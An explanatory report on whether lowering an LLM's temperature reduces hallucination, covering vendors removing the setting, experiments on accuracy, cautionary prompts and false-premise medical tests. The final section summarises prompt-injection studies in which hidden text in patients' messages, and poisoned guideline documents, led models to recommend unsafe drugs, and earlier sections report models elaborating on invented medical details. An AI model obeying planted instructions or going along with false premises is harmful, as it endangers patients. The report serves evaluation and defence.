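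The model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues, who dispute that hallucination is inevitable, describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theory therefore allows for a product that makes no errors, but that product has to refuse some questions, and a buyer can ask the vendor how many.

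"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess so often because developers reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular language model tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes telling the model that it will lose points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. This change could move "I don't know" to the top of the model's ranking of possible answers, which lowering the temperature can't do.

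The theory extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could have produced. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by defining errors separately, but it still assumes that the training data are free of mistakes and that facts follow no pattern. Mistakes in real training data would lead to more errors, while the patterns that many real facts follow would lead to fewer.

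A shop's returns policy falls in between, because a model that hasn't seen it can guess from other shops' policies and will be right more often than 1 time in 365.

Other errors come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Using a reasoning model fixed this error, but makers have been removing the temperature control from such models.

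### What the setting does on current models

Google discouraged low temperatures before it removed the control. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature, but Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for the default of 1.0. The guide warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning, but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a model working through a long draft sometimes writes a sentence much like an earlier one, and if it always picks the most probable continuation, it may write the same passage again. A low temperature that a vendor advertises may therefore make a product built on Gemini 3 worse.

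Anthropic removed the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) advises developers to use the prompt to influence the output's style instead. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud service, so its editor stopped working with the model on that service. The company confirmed that the bug was its own in a thread on its support forum, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

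When a request fails, as Cursor's did, the vendor at least learns that the setting is gone. Vendors who reach the same model through an intermediary may not find out. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through a single interface, drops the temperature from requests to Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds but the setting has no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5. Two vendors could therefore set a temperature of 0.2 for the same Claude model, and one would get an error while the other, using OpenRouter, would get an answer at the default temperature.

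Anthropic's newer models keep the restriction. According to AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, launched in June 2026, also requires top-p to be unset or at least 0.99, so developers can't use top-p to get nearly greedy output either. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits the number of candidates). They can still choose among five effort levels.

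Google deprecated the same three settings on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These two models ignore the settings, but Google says future model generations will return an error.

A product can also lose its low temperature even if its vendor changes nothing. In May 2026, a user in the Google developer forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* reported that developers could still change the temperature of Gemini 3.5 Flash through the API. According to Google's list of API changes, on 8 October Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting. If the user was right, an assistant built on the older model could have run at 0.2 until that day and then switched to the default temperature.

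Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in its next generation, on 13 October. Under the plan announced in July, requests to Argon that include a temperature should fail. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, has four thinking levels and uses the second highest by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

The temperature setting still works on some models, including some smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning switched off. Companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen, can set the temperature themselves. Google also still serves its Gemini 2.5 models, which predate its advice to keep the default, to customers who already used them. "Runs at low temperature" may therefore accurately describe a product built on an older or self-hosted model. For a product built on the newest models from Anthropic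 or Google, the phrase probably refers to a setting that has no effect or that the vendor has had to delete.

A buyer who hears this claim should ask which model the product uses, which version, and whether requests go directly to the model maker or through an intermediary. The maker's documentation will then usually show whether the setting has any effect. The buyer can also run a rough test without access to the software, by asking the product the same open-ended question twenty times in separate conversations. In the Feynman experiment, a thousand answers at temperature zero all began with the same 102 tokens. If a product's answers differ from the first sentence on, the model is probably not running near temperature zero. Identical answers are weaker evidence of a low temperature, because some products store and reuse replies.

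Google instead suggests that developers who want consistent output from the newer Gemini models write explicit rules into the system instruction. A vendor who does this relies on an instruction, which the model can fail to follow, in place of a setting that controlled how the software picked tokens.

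## Experiments that vary temperature

Researchers can test whether a low temperature makes a particular model more accurate, which the formula cannot predict, by asking it the same questions at several temperatures. They have mostly found that average accuracy changes little between temperatures of 0 and 1. Most of the large changes come from experiments with few cases, or with questions chosen because the model had already answered them correctly.

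### Questions about documents

The largest of these experiments resembles how many companies use LLMs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave 35 models a collection of documents and asked questions about them. The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so Roig controlled the temperature directly. Every model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. Together the models processed 172 billion tokens.

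Grading answers about real documents is slow because somebody must first establish what the documents contain. Roig avoided this by inventing the facts first, a method introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). For example, software filled a database with landlords, tenants, dates and rents, then used templates to write leases from it. A program could therefore mark every answer against the database, without human graders or a second language model.

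Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others for a total or a comparison across several. The rest were unanswerable because they asked about something absent, such as a company that none of the documents mention or a clause that a particular lease lacks. Roig calculates the fabrication rate from both kinds of unanswerable question.

| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
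|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

At the shortest length, roughly 24,000 English words, most of the leading models ranked below GLM 4.5 fabricated 5 to 7 per cent of the time, and the median model about 25 per cent. Fabrication usually increased with document length. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 70 per cent at 200,000. Every model Roig tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated at least 10 per cent of the time, but those tests did not include GLM 4.5.

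All of these rates are somewhat optimistic, because Roig picked the lowest rate for each model after seeing the results for every temperature and all the hardware used. A deployer has to choose the temperature beforehand.

Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the temperature. At the shortest length, overall accuracy ranged across models from 25 to 97 per cent, a spread of 72 points, while the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy varied by about 8 points. A 2-point gap is also close to measurement noise. When Roig ran Qwen3 235B at temperature zero on two servers of the same type, the fabrication rates were 24.0 and 21.6 per cent.

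Two models that are equally good at finding facts can also differ widely in how often they fabricate. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about nine in ten of the facts that were in a single document. When asked about things that don't exist, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B about 50 per cent, each at its best temperature. A vendor that tested only questions with answers would miss this difference, and no temperature setting would remove it.

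Roig's leases are tidier than most companies' files, which may contain drafts, scanning errors and contradictions. Roig says that a model that fails on such documents will fail on real ones, but that success on them does not guarantee success elsewhere. Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, though none of the 35 models is Kamiwaza's. When the paper appeared, other researchers had not repeated the work with a different method.

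### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models, which would make a low temperature a poor choice for a product meant to stick to the facts. The evidence is a count over 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the three higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 combinations (53 per cent), and a temperature of zero had the lowest in the other 42 (47 per cent). A temperature of zero had the best overall accuracy in 54 (60 per cent).

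This count compares temperature zero with the best of the three other settings, so zero can win fewer than half the comparisons and still be the best single setting. If temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come out best, zero would have won about 22 or 23 of the 90 comparisons. It won 42 (47 per cent) on fabrication and 54 on accuracy. The other three settings shared the remaining 48 wins on fabrication, an average of 16 each. Unless nearly all of those went to one setting, a deployer who had to pick one temperature for every model would have picked zero.

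However, the figures do not prove that zero is better. Roig does not say how ties were counted, and some did occur. On one type of hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 had the same fabrication rate, 14.38 per cent, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. If ties were counted in favour of zero, the count for zero is too high.

The 90 combinations are not independent either, because the same model appears at several document lengths and on different hardware. A model that does well at temperature zero on one server will probably do well on another. But this dependence alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even if the 90 combinations carried only as much information as 35 independent comparisons, one for each model, chance would seldom raise temperature zero's share from 25 per cent to much above 40.

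More seriously, luck may not affect the four settings equally. At a temperature of 1 the eight runs differ, so averaging them cancels some of the luck, but at zero the runs may be nearly identical, so averaging cancels little. A setting with a more variable score comes out best more often, and also worst more often, even if it is no better on average. If the eight runs at zero were identical, the runs at the other settings were independent, and single runs varied equally at every setting, zero would score best about 39 per cent of the time with no real advantage. Compared with that figure, the 47 per cent on fabrication could easily be luck, but the 60 per cent on accuracy would still be hard to explain that way.

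Roig's counts therefore give some support to temperature zero on overall accuracy, but on fabrication they don't clearly favour either zero or higher temperatures. They don't show that raising the temperature reduces fabrication for most models, and for some models it increased fabrication. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 7.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 9.8 per cent at temperature 1.

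### Answers that never end

Roig found better evidence against temperature zero in a different kind of failure, in which a model repeats itself until the software cuts it off at the maximum length. Of the ten worst-affected models, eight did this less often at each higher temperature, and the other two did it less often at temperature 1 than at zero.

| Model and length of documents | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
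|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

GLM 4.7 produced runaway answers 48 times as often at a temperature of zero as at 1. The ratio is so large partly because the rate at 1 was only about one answer in 2,000. Still, the extra failures at zero amounted to about 25 in every 1,000 answers. GLM 4.7 failed much less often with shorter documents, but Roig calculates that its rate of 0.29 per cent at 128,000 tokens would mean about 640 failed answers a month for 1,000 users who each asked ten questions a day.

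Roig's explanation is that random sampling sometimes picks a token that breaks a loop, which greedy decoding cannot do. This fits Google's warning about Gemini 3, although Roig tested no Google models.

At 32,000 tokens, most models gave almost no runaway answers at any temperature. A shop assistant that reads two paragraphs of a returns policy is therefore at little risk. A law firm that loads hundreds of pages of contracts into a model should ask the vendor about the problem, because a low temperature may make the product fail more often at that length. Users will at least notice a runaway answer, unlike a plausible wrong one.

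### Starting from right answers, or from wrong ones

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found a much stronger effect on accuracy than Roig did. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, they put general knowledge questions to five models, which had to answer from memory in at most five tokens. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in ten steps and collected ten answers to each question at each step. Accuracy fell steadily for every model on all three sets of questions. The two small Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases.

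But they used only questions that the model had already answered correctly at temperature zero, 1,000 for each model and question set. Every model therefore started with a perfect score, which a higher temperature could lower but not raise. The experiment could not show whether a higher temperature would correct answers that were wrong at zero.

This selection can reverse the result. In the earlier example where Year A was right for only 30 of 100 questions, the model did better at a temperature of 1 than at zero. A researcher who kept only the 30 questions that the model got right at zero would see accuracy fall from 100 to 55 per cent and might conclude that the higher temperature had made the model less accurate.

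Fastowski and colleagues reasonably excluded questions the model could not answer, because they wanted to measure how stable its correct answers are. They found, for instance, that correct answers were more stable for numbers and places than for people's names. A vendor cannot use their results to determine whether a lower temperature would reduce the number of wrong answers overall. Half of their temperature settings were also above 1, which is higher than a customer service assistant is ever likely to use.

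*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes the opposite selection and tests whether changing the temperature corrects confident wrong answers. At temperatures up to 0.5, the models repeated the same wrong name in more than 82 to 86 per cent of new attempts. At 0.7, a Mistral model still did so 68 per cent of the time and a Qwen model 72 per cent, and they gave the right name in fewer than 7.1 per cent of attempts. At 1, they repeated the error less often, but their answers became incoherent instead of correct.

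Changing the temperature could only help here, and it helped very little. If a product confidently gives a wrong answer, raising the temperature or asking again is unlikely to produce the right one.

A small medical experiment contains both situations. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four emergency cases from a training course for doctors and asked it for three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. At each of five temperatures, they ran each case 250 times with the physical examination findings and 250 times without them, for 10,000 answers in all. The table gives the share of answers that put the correct diagnosis first.

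| Correct diagnosis | With examination, at 0 | With examination, at 1 | Without, at 0 | Without, at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myxedema coma (severe thyroid deficiency) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Ascending cholangitis (infected bile ducts) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection) | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
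| Average | 100% | 89.4% | 50% | 48% |

When given the examination findings, GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first in all four cases, so a higher temperature could only lower its accuracy, which fell on average from 100 to 89.4 per cent. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that low temperatures may be preferable for clinical uses that require reliability.

Without those findings, there is little case for a low temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model put the wrong diagnosis first all 250 times for the thyroid patient and all 250 for the patient with infected bile ducts. Raising the temperature to 1 corrected 9 per cent of the answers about the thyroid patient and none about the bile duct patient, and it made 17 per cent of the answers about the patient with meningitis wrong. Average accuracy fell only from 50 to 48 per cent.

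The answers about the thyroid patient also changed in a way the table does not show. At temperature 0, the correct diagnosis was always on the list but never first. At temperature 1, it was sometimes first but was missing from 17 per cent of the lists. The higher temperature is therefore slightly better for a doctor who reads only the first of the three diagnoses, but worse for one who reads them all.

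A hospital could not treat the 100 per cent result at temperature zero as an accuracy rate. The 250 repetitions measure precisely how much GPT-4o's answers vary on one patient, but they give no indication of how well it would do on a fifth patient.

### The same questions at two temperatures

A fairer test for a buyer's purposes keeps every question, whether or not the model can answer it, and changes only the temperature. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, using 1,094 questions and four open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. They compared temperatures of 0 and 1 and kept the model version, prompt, reasoning settings and maximum length the same.

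The questions concern obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, a model asked for Mother Teresa's date of birth should give both 26 and 27 August 1910. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it gave every documented version and nothing wrong. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model, or about five questions out of 1,094. Among the questions whose result changed, they tested whether more changed in one direction than in the other, and found no significant difference for any model.

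That is good evidence that temperature made little difference to the total, but individual answers may still have changed. Requiring a complete answer is also a strict standard, because a reply that gives only one of the two dates fails without being false. At temperature zero, the share of answers that contained a wrong version, or none of the right ones, was up to 1.4 points lower for three models and 0.9 points higher for the fourth.

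Other settings had a much larger effect than temperature. With GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised the share of complete answers by about 13 points, while changing the temperature changed it by 0.2 points. A vendor of such a product would do better to advertise its reasoning setting than its temperature. However, more reasoning slightly reduced the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

The results were similar when models received a text to work from. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, health questions together with the relevant passages. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how closely its facts matched those in a reference answer. The scores of three of the models varied by less than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1.

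The fourth model, Falcon-7B, was the weakest at every temperature, and its score on consumer health questions fell from 0.60 at zero to 0.47 at 1. A vendor that uses a small or weak model may therefore have a reason to keep the temperature low. All four models scored highest at 0.3 on the consumer health questions and at zero on questions drawn from biomedical research, although most of the differences were too small to matter. The score measures resemblance to a reference answer, so a correct answer that included extra facts could score lower.

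### When the rest of the product changes too

The effect of temperature may depend on the other parts of the product. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. They counted errors such as adding a technology that did not exist when the candidate held the job, or one from a cloud provider the candidate had not used.

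Without safeguards against such errors, the model made an average of 2.48 per résumé at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. With explicit instructions, automatic checks and a second model reviewing the result, it averaged 0.12 at temperature 0 and 0.24 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature thus seemed to increase errors in the product without safeguards but reduce them in the one with safeguards.

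The evidence for both differences is weak. The unprotected results varied so much from one résumé to another that the standard deviation exceeded the average at every temperature. In the protected version, the averages of 0.12 and 0.24 errors per résumé represent only three and six errors in total. Indukuri and Agrawal put most weight on the anachronisms, which rose from one to four, and suggest that the model follows its instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. In one example at a temperature of 1, it credited a bank analyst with experience in a search technology that became common only years after the job ended.

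The protections made far more difference than temperature did, though the measured gap is too large. The same program removed unfamiliar cloud services from the résumés and then counted them, so it was bound to find none. Excluding that category, the protected version still produced fewer anachronisms at every temperature (one versus seven at temperature zero).

### From experiments to products on sale

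These experiments are good evidence for a vendor's claim that a lower temperature makes answers more alike. GPT-4o named an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per case over 250 runs at a temperature of 0, and 26 at a temperature of 1. The evidence that a lower temperature makes answers more factual is much weaker. When researchers kept all the questions and stayed between 0 and 1, capable models usually gained or lost no more than a point or two. Even GLM 4.5 fabricated nearly 2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0 with the shortest documents.

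No experiment here tested a finished commercial product. Roig placed the documents directly in the model's input, so its results leave out any search errors. A product's filters might catch some of the extra errors that a higher temperature causes, which would make the setting matter even less. The experiments also didn't use ordinary questions with false details planted in them, and such details could change the effect of temperature.

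SiteSpeak recommends a temperature of 0.1 to 0.3 for customer support, but Roig tested nothing between 0 and 0.4. Jarrett and colleagues tried 0.25 and Arumugam and colleagues tried 0.3, and both got results close to those at zero. However, this is weak evidence about how a different model would answer questions from a shop's customers.

The commercial models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, are also several generations old, and researchers often cannot vary the temperature on newer ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models with *HalluHard*, which is built on 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding. They describe the effect of temperature on hallucination as negligible, but they could not set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT models. They could still compare models with and without web search, which made a large difference. Claude Opus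 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without it and about 30 per cent with it.

If a product's temperature can still be changed, usually only the vendor can run the missing experiment on how the setting affects errors. The vendor would run a sample of real customers' questions through the whole product several times at each of two temperatures and count the wrong answers at each. The sample would have to include questions the product currently gets wrong and questions its documents cannot answer. Without this experiment, the vendor can claim only that the setting makes answers vary less, not how much it reduces errors.

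## Experiments with instructions, false premises and hostile input

A vendor who can no longer set the temperature can still write instructions, as Google recommends. Vendors typically tell the model to answer only from the supplied documents, to add nothing, or to say when it does not know. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, nearly all in medicine, show that such instructions can remove many errors, though the number varies widely between models. They also show that a product with a low error rate on ordinary questions can have a high one when a question contains a false detail, and can fail almost every time when somebody has tampered with its input.

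### Instructions in ordinary use

Several hospitals in Taiwan used an LLM to help nurses write handover notes, which tell the next shift how each patient is doing. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and inferences, and they required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the software now displays those figures directly from the record instead of using the model. Their decision is somewhat more credible because they had written the instruction themselves and wanted the feature to work. They kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

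Giving the model the right documents can reduce hallucinations more than telling it to be careful. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system that flags possible problems in prescriptions. In a test on 213 prescriptions, the model alone hallucinated on 42 (19.7 per cent), for example by warning of a drug interaction that the package insert does not mention. With drug information supplied by the system, the model hallucinated on 10 (4.7 per cent). Both versions processed the same prescriptions, and the added information eliminated hallucinations on 33, introduced one on a single prescription and left 9 with hallucinations.

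The improved system raised 94 flags, only 7 fewer than before, and the number that were not hallucinations rose from 59 to 84, so it did not get this result by raising fewer flags. Most of the remaining errors concerned interactions in prescriptions for more than two drugs, and the study suggests that the model may still go beyond the supplied text when several package inserts overlap.

Context made an even larger difference in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, which had GPT-5 assign procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. The number of hallucinated codes ranged from 2 to 105 across five set-ups. A vendor who says only that a product uses GPT-5 therefore tells the buyer very little about its error rate.

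The subject of a question can matter more than its wording. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders and fabricated 35 of its 176 citations. It fabricated 17 per cent for general requests and 24 per cent for specialised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rate was 6 per cent for major depression and almost 30 per cent for the less familiar binge eating and body dysmorphic disorders. A product demonstration on a well-known subject may therefore make a tool look better than it is.

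The same experiment gives another reason to distrust advertisements for "linked" citations. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to an article online, for 33 of the fabricated citations. Of these DOIs, 21 led to unrelated articles, so a check that only tested whether the link opened would have passed them.

### What caution costs

A cautionary instruction can also make a product decline questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which the documents answer 900. It gets 45 of those wrong and invents answers to 50 of the other 100, for 95 errors in all. The shop then adds "say if you do not know". The assistant now gets 30 of the answerable questions wrong and invents 10 answers, for 40 errors in all, but it also declines 90 questions that the documents answer.

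The vendor could truthfully report that errors had fallen from 95 to 40. But the shop's staff would have to handle 130 more questions, 90 that the assistant needlessly declined and 40 that it used to answer with made-up information. If each error costs the shop $40 and each extra question costs $5 in staff time, the instruction saves $2,200 and costs $650. If an error costs only $5, the instruction saves $275 and still costs $650, so it is not worth having. A vendor who reports only the fall in errors leaves out the number of extra questions, which the shop needs to decide whether to use the instruction.

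Omission is another problem. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) sets out a way to grade errors in summaries of medical consultations. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a London company that sells software for producing such summaries. Respan (2026), another vendor, gives the results as a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. The hallucinations were more often serious, as 44 per cent were classed as major, against 16.7 per cent of the omissions. But a buyer who asked only about hallucinations would not learn about the omissions, which were more frequent.

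Extra checks also take time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a medical system called MedROAD V2, in which mandatory web-search verification cut the hallucination rate from about 10 to about 3 per cent but made answers take three to five times as long. That delay might be acceptable for a written report but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

### One invented detail

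Ordinary questions sometimes contain mistakes. A patient may misremember the name of a test, or a tired doctor may type the wrong one. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond to such mistakes. They created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition into each.

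Six models responded to the cases in three set-ups: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and temperature zero. Each model gave 300 answers in each set-up, for a total of 5,400. Omar and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining how to treat the nonexistent condition. Under this narrow definition, an answer that ignored the invented detail but got everything else wrong would not have counted.

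On average, the models hallucinated in 66 per cent of cases by default and 44 per cent with the cautionary prompt. GPT-4o did best, and the prompt reduced its rate from 53 to 23 per cent. The other five models therefore averaged about 69 per cent by default and 48 per cent with the prompt. Shorter versions of the cases produced slightly more hallucinations than longer ones with the same medical content.

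The prompt was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. In it, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". The average reduction was smaller, at a third, but the reduction for GPT-4o was larger than he says.

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant improvement. A likely reason is that the invented detail was already in the model's input, so the most probable continuation often treated it as true. A temperature of zero would make the model produce that answer more consistently.

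Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. According to Respan, *npj Digital Medicine* published this follow-up in 2026. By default, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, adopting or elaborating on the invented detail in 65 per cent of runs. With a cautionary prompt, it did so in 7.67 per cent. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 11 per cent for the lower figure.

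| Model | Default | With cautionary prompt | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models other than GPT-4o (average) | about 69% | about 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

This is good news for vendors who write and test such prompts, but they can't assume that a result from one model will hold for the next. If a vendor moved a product from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and kept the cautionary line, its error rate on cases like these would fall from 23 to under 8 per cent. If somebody deleted the line during the move, perhaps because they expected the newer model to need less guidance, the rate would rise to 65 per cent, even though an outsider would see the same product with a better model.

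The experiment did not measure how often this caution would lead a model to question genuine details. All 300 cases contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. Real patients do have rare diseases and unusual test results, and a doctor would soon stop using an assistant that doubted all of them. A fairer test would mix invented details with genuine but obscure ones and report both kinds of mistake.

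In an informal test, *I Tried to Trick 7 AI Models With Fake Facts*, ademolabalogun (2026) asked models to judge 20 false statements about history and 20 true ones. No model accepted any of the false statements. Invented medical terms may be harder to recognise than false history, but the difference in task probably matters more. These models had to judge whether a statement was true, whereas those in the medical experiment had to help with a patient and could assume the description was accurate. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports a similar weakness. It found that models often go along with illogical medical requests and that targeted training helps.

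### How often real questions contain false details

Critics can fairly object that real clinical cases rarely include a fictional disease. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that tried to make medical models fail. Chang and colleagues judged that only 11 resembled questions a clinician might plausibly ask in routine work. They did not count Omar and colleagues' experiment among the 11 because they classed its invented details as intentional misrepresentation.

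That is a good reason not to treat 66 per cent as the error rate a hospital should expect, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because a model receives the same words whether somebody invented a term or garbled it. Chang and colleagues accept that real clinical input may contain misinformation, and their 11 realistic studies include one on cancer patients' questions that contain false assumptions.

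In a later, more realistic test, researchers at Mount Sinai inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries (HLTH, *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat such claims when they appear in realistic hospital notes. A hospital product that summarises records would face this kind of input whenever a record contained a mistake. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) extends the method beyond medicine, with questions on health, finance and law that include a confidently stated false fact.

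The most useful comparison for a buyer includes questions with and without false premises in the same test. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. The models made clinically consequential errors in 26.7 per cent of answers to those 45 questions and 1.8 per cent of answers to the rest.

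The overall rate on such a test depends on the share of questions with false premises. With 45 false-premise questions in 100, it is about 13 per cent. With only one in 100, the same models would have an overall rate of about 2 per cent, and with none, 1.8 per cent. A vendor could therefore truthfully report 2 per cent for a product that gets more than a quarter of its false-premise questions seriously wrong. The customers who ask those questions also most need correcting, because they already believe something false.

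### Unsafe orders and planted text

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) tested 20 open-weight models on 601 clinical cases. After receiving an unsafe instruction, the models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Without a reminder, they chose a potentially harmful action 16.6 per cent of the time. Brief reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced this to 10.1 per cent, a drop of only about two fifths. The reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. The paper calls the work a proof of concept and does not offer it as an estimate of risk in a working hospital.

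A prompt injection is more dangerous than an open instruction because the user may not know about it. For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model. In half of them, they added hidden instructions to the patient's message before the model received it, to make it recommend something unsafe or unsuitable, such as an opioid for a headache or, for nausea in pregnancy, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

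Three small commercial models were each tested on 12 medical scenarios, three times with the hidden text and three times without it. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations with the hidden text. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation every time, while Claude 3 Haiku did not give it in 6 of 36 conversations, including all three about thalidomide. In 75 of the 108 conversations, the unsafe advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question.

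Lee and colleagues then tried a different version of the attack on three more capable models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fifteen conversations about one drug are too few to estimate a precise rate for any of these models, but they show that greater capability did not by itself make a model safe.

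OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks untrusted data last, may not help against this attack, because the hidden text arrived as part of the user's own message and the model may have had no way to tell that the patient hadn't written it. The simulated attacker was also unusually powerful. Someone who can alter messages on their way from a patient's browser could perhaps alter the replies too, without having to deceive the model. The results therefore show how a model responds once the hostile text reaches it, but not how hard it would be to get the text there.

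For a product that uses RAG, hostile input may be more likely to come from a doctored document. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of this with 500 patient cases. For each case, the model sees two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one altered, and has to choose the more trustworthy. A vendor could run a similar test with its own documents. Text need not be a deliberate attack to influence a model, since Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) reports that advertising can affect what a model recommends.

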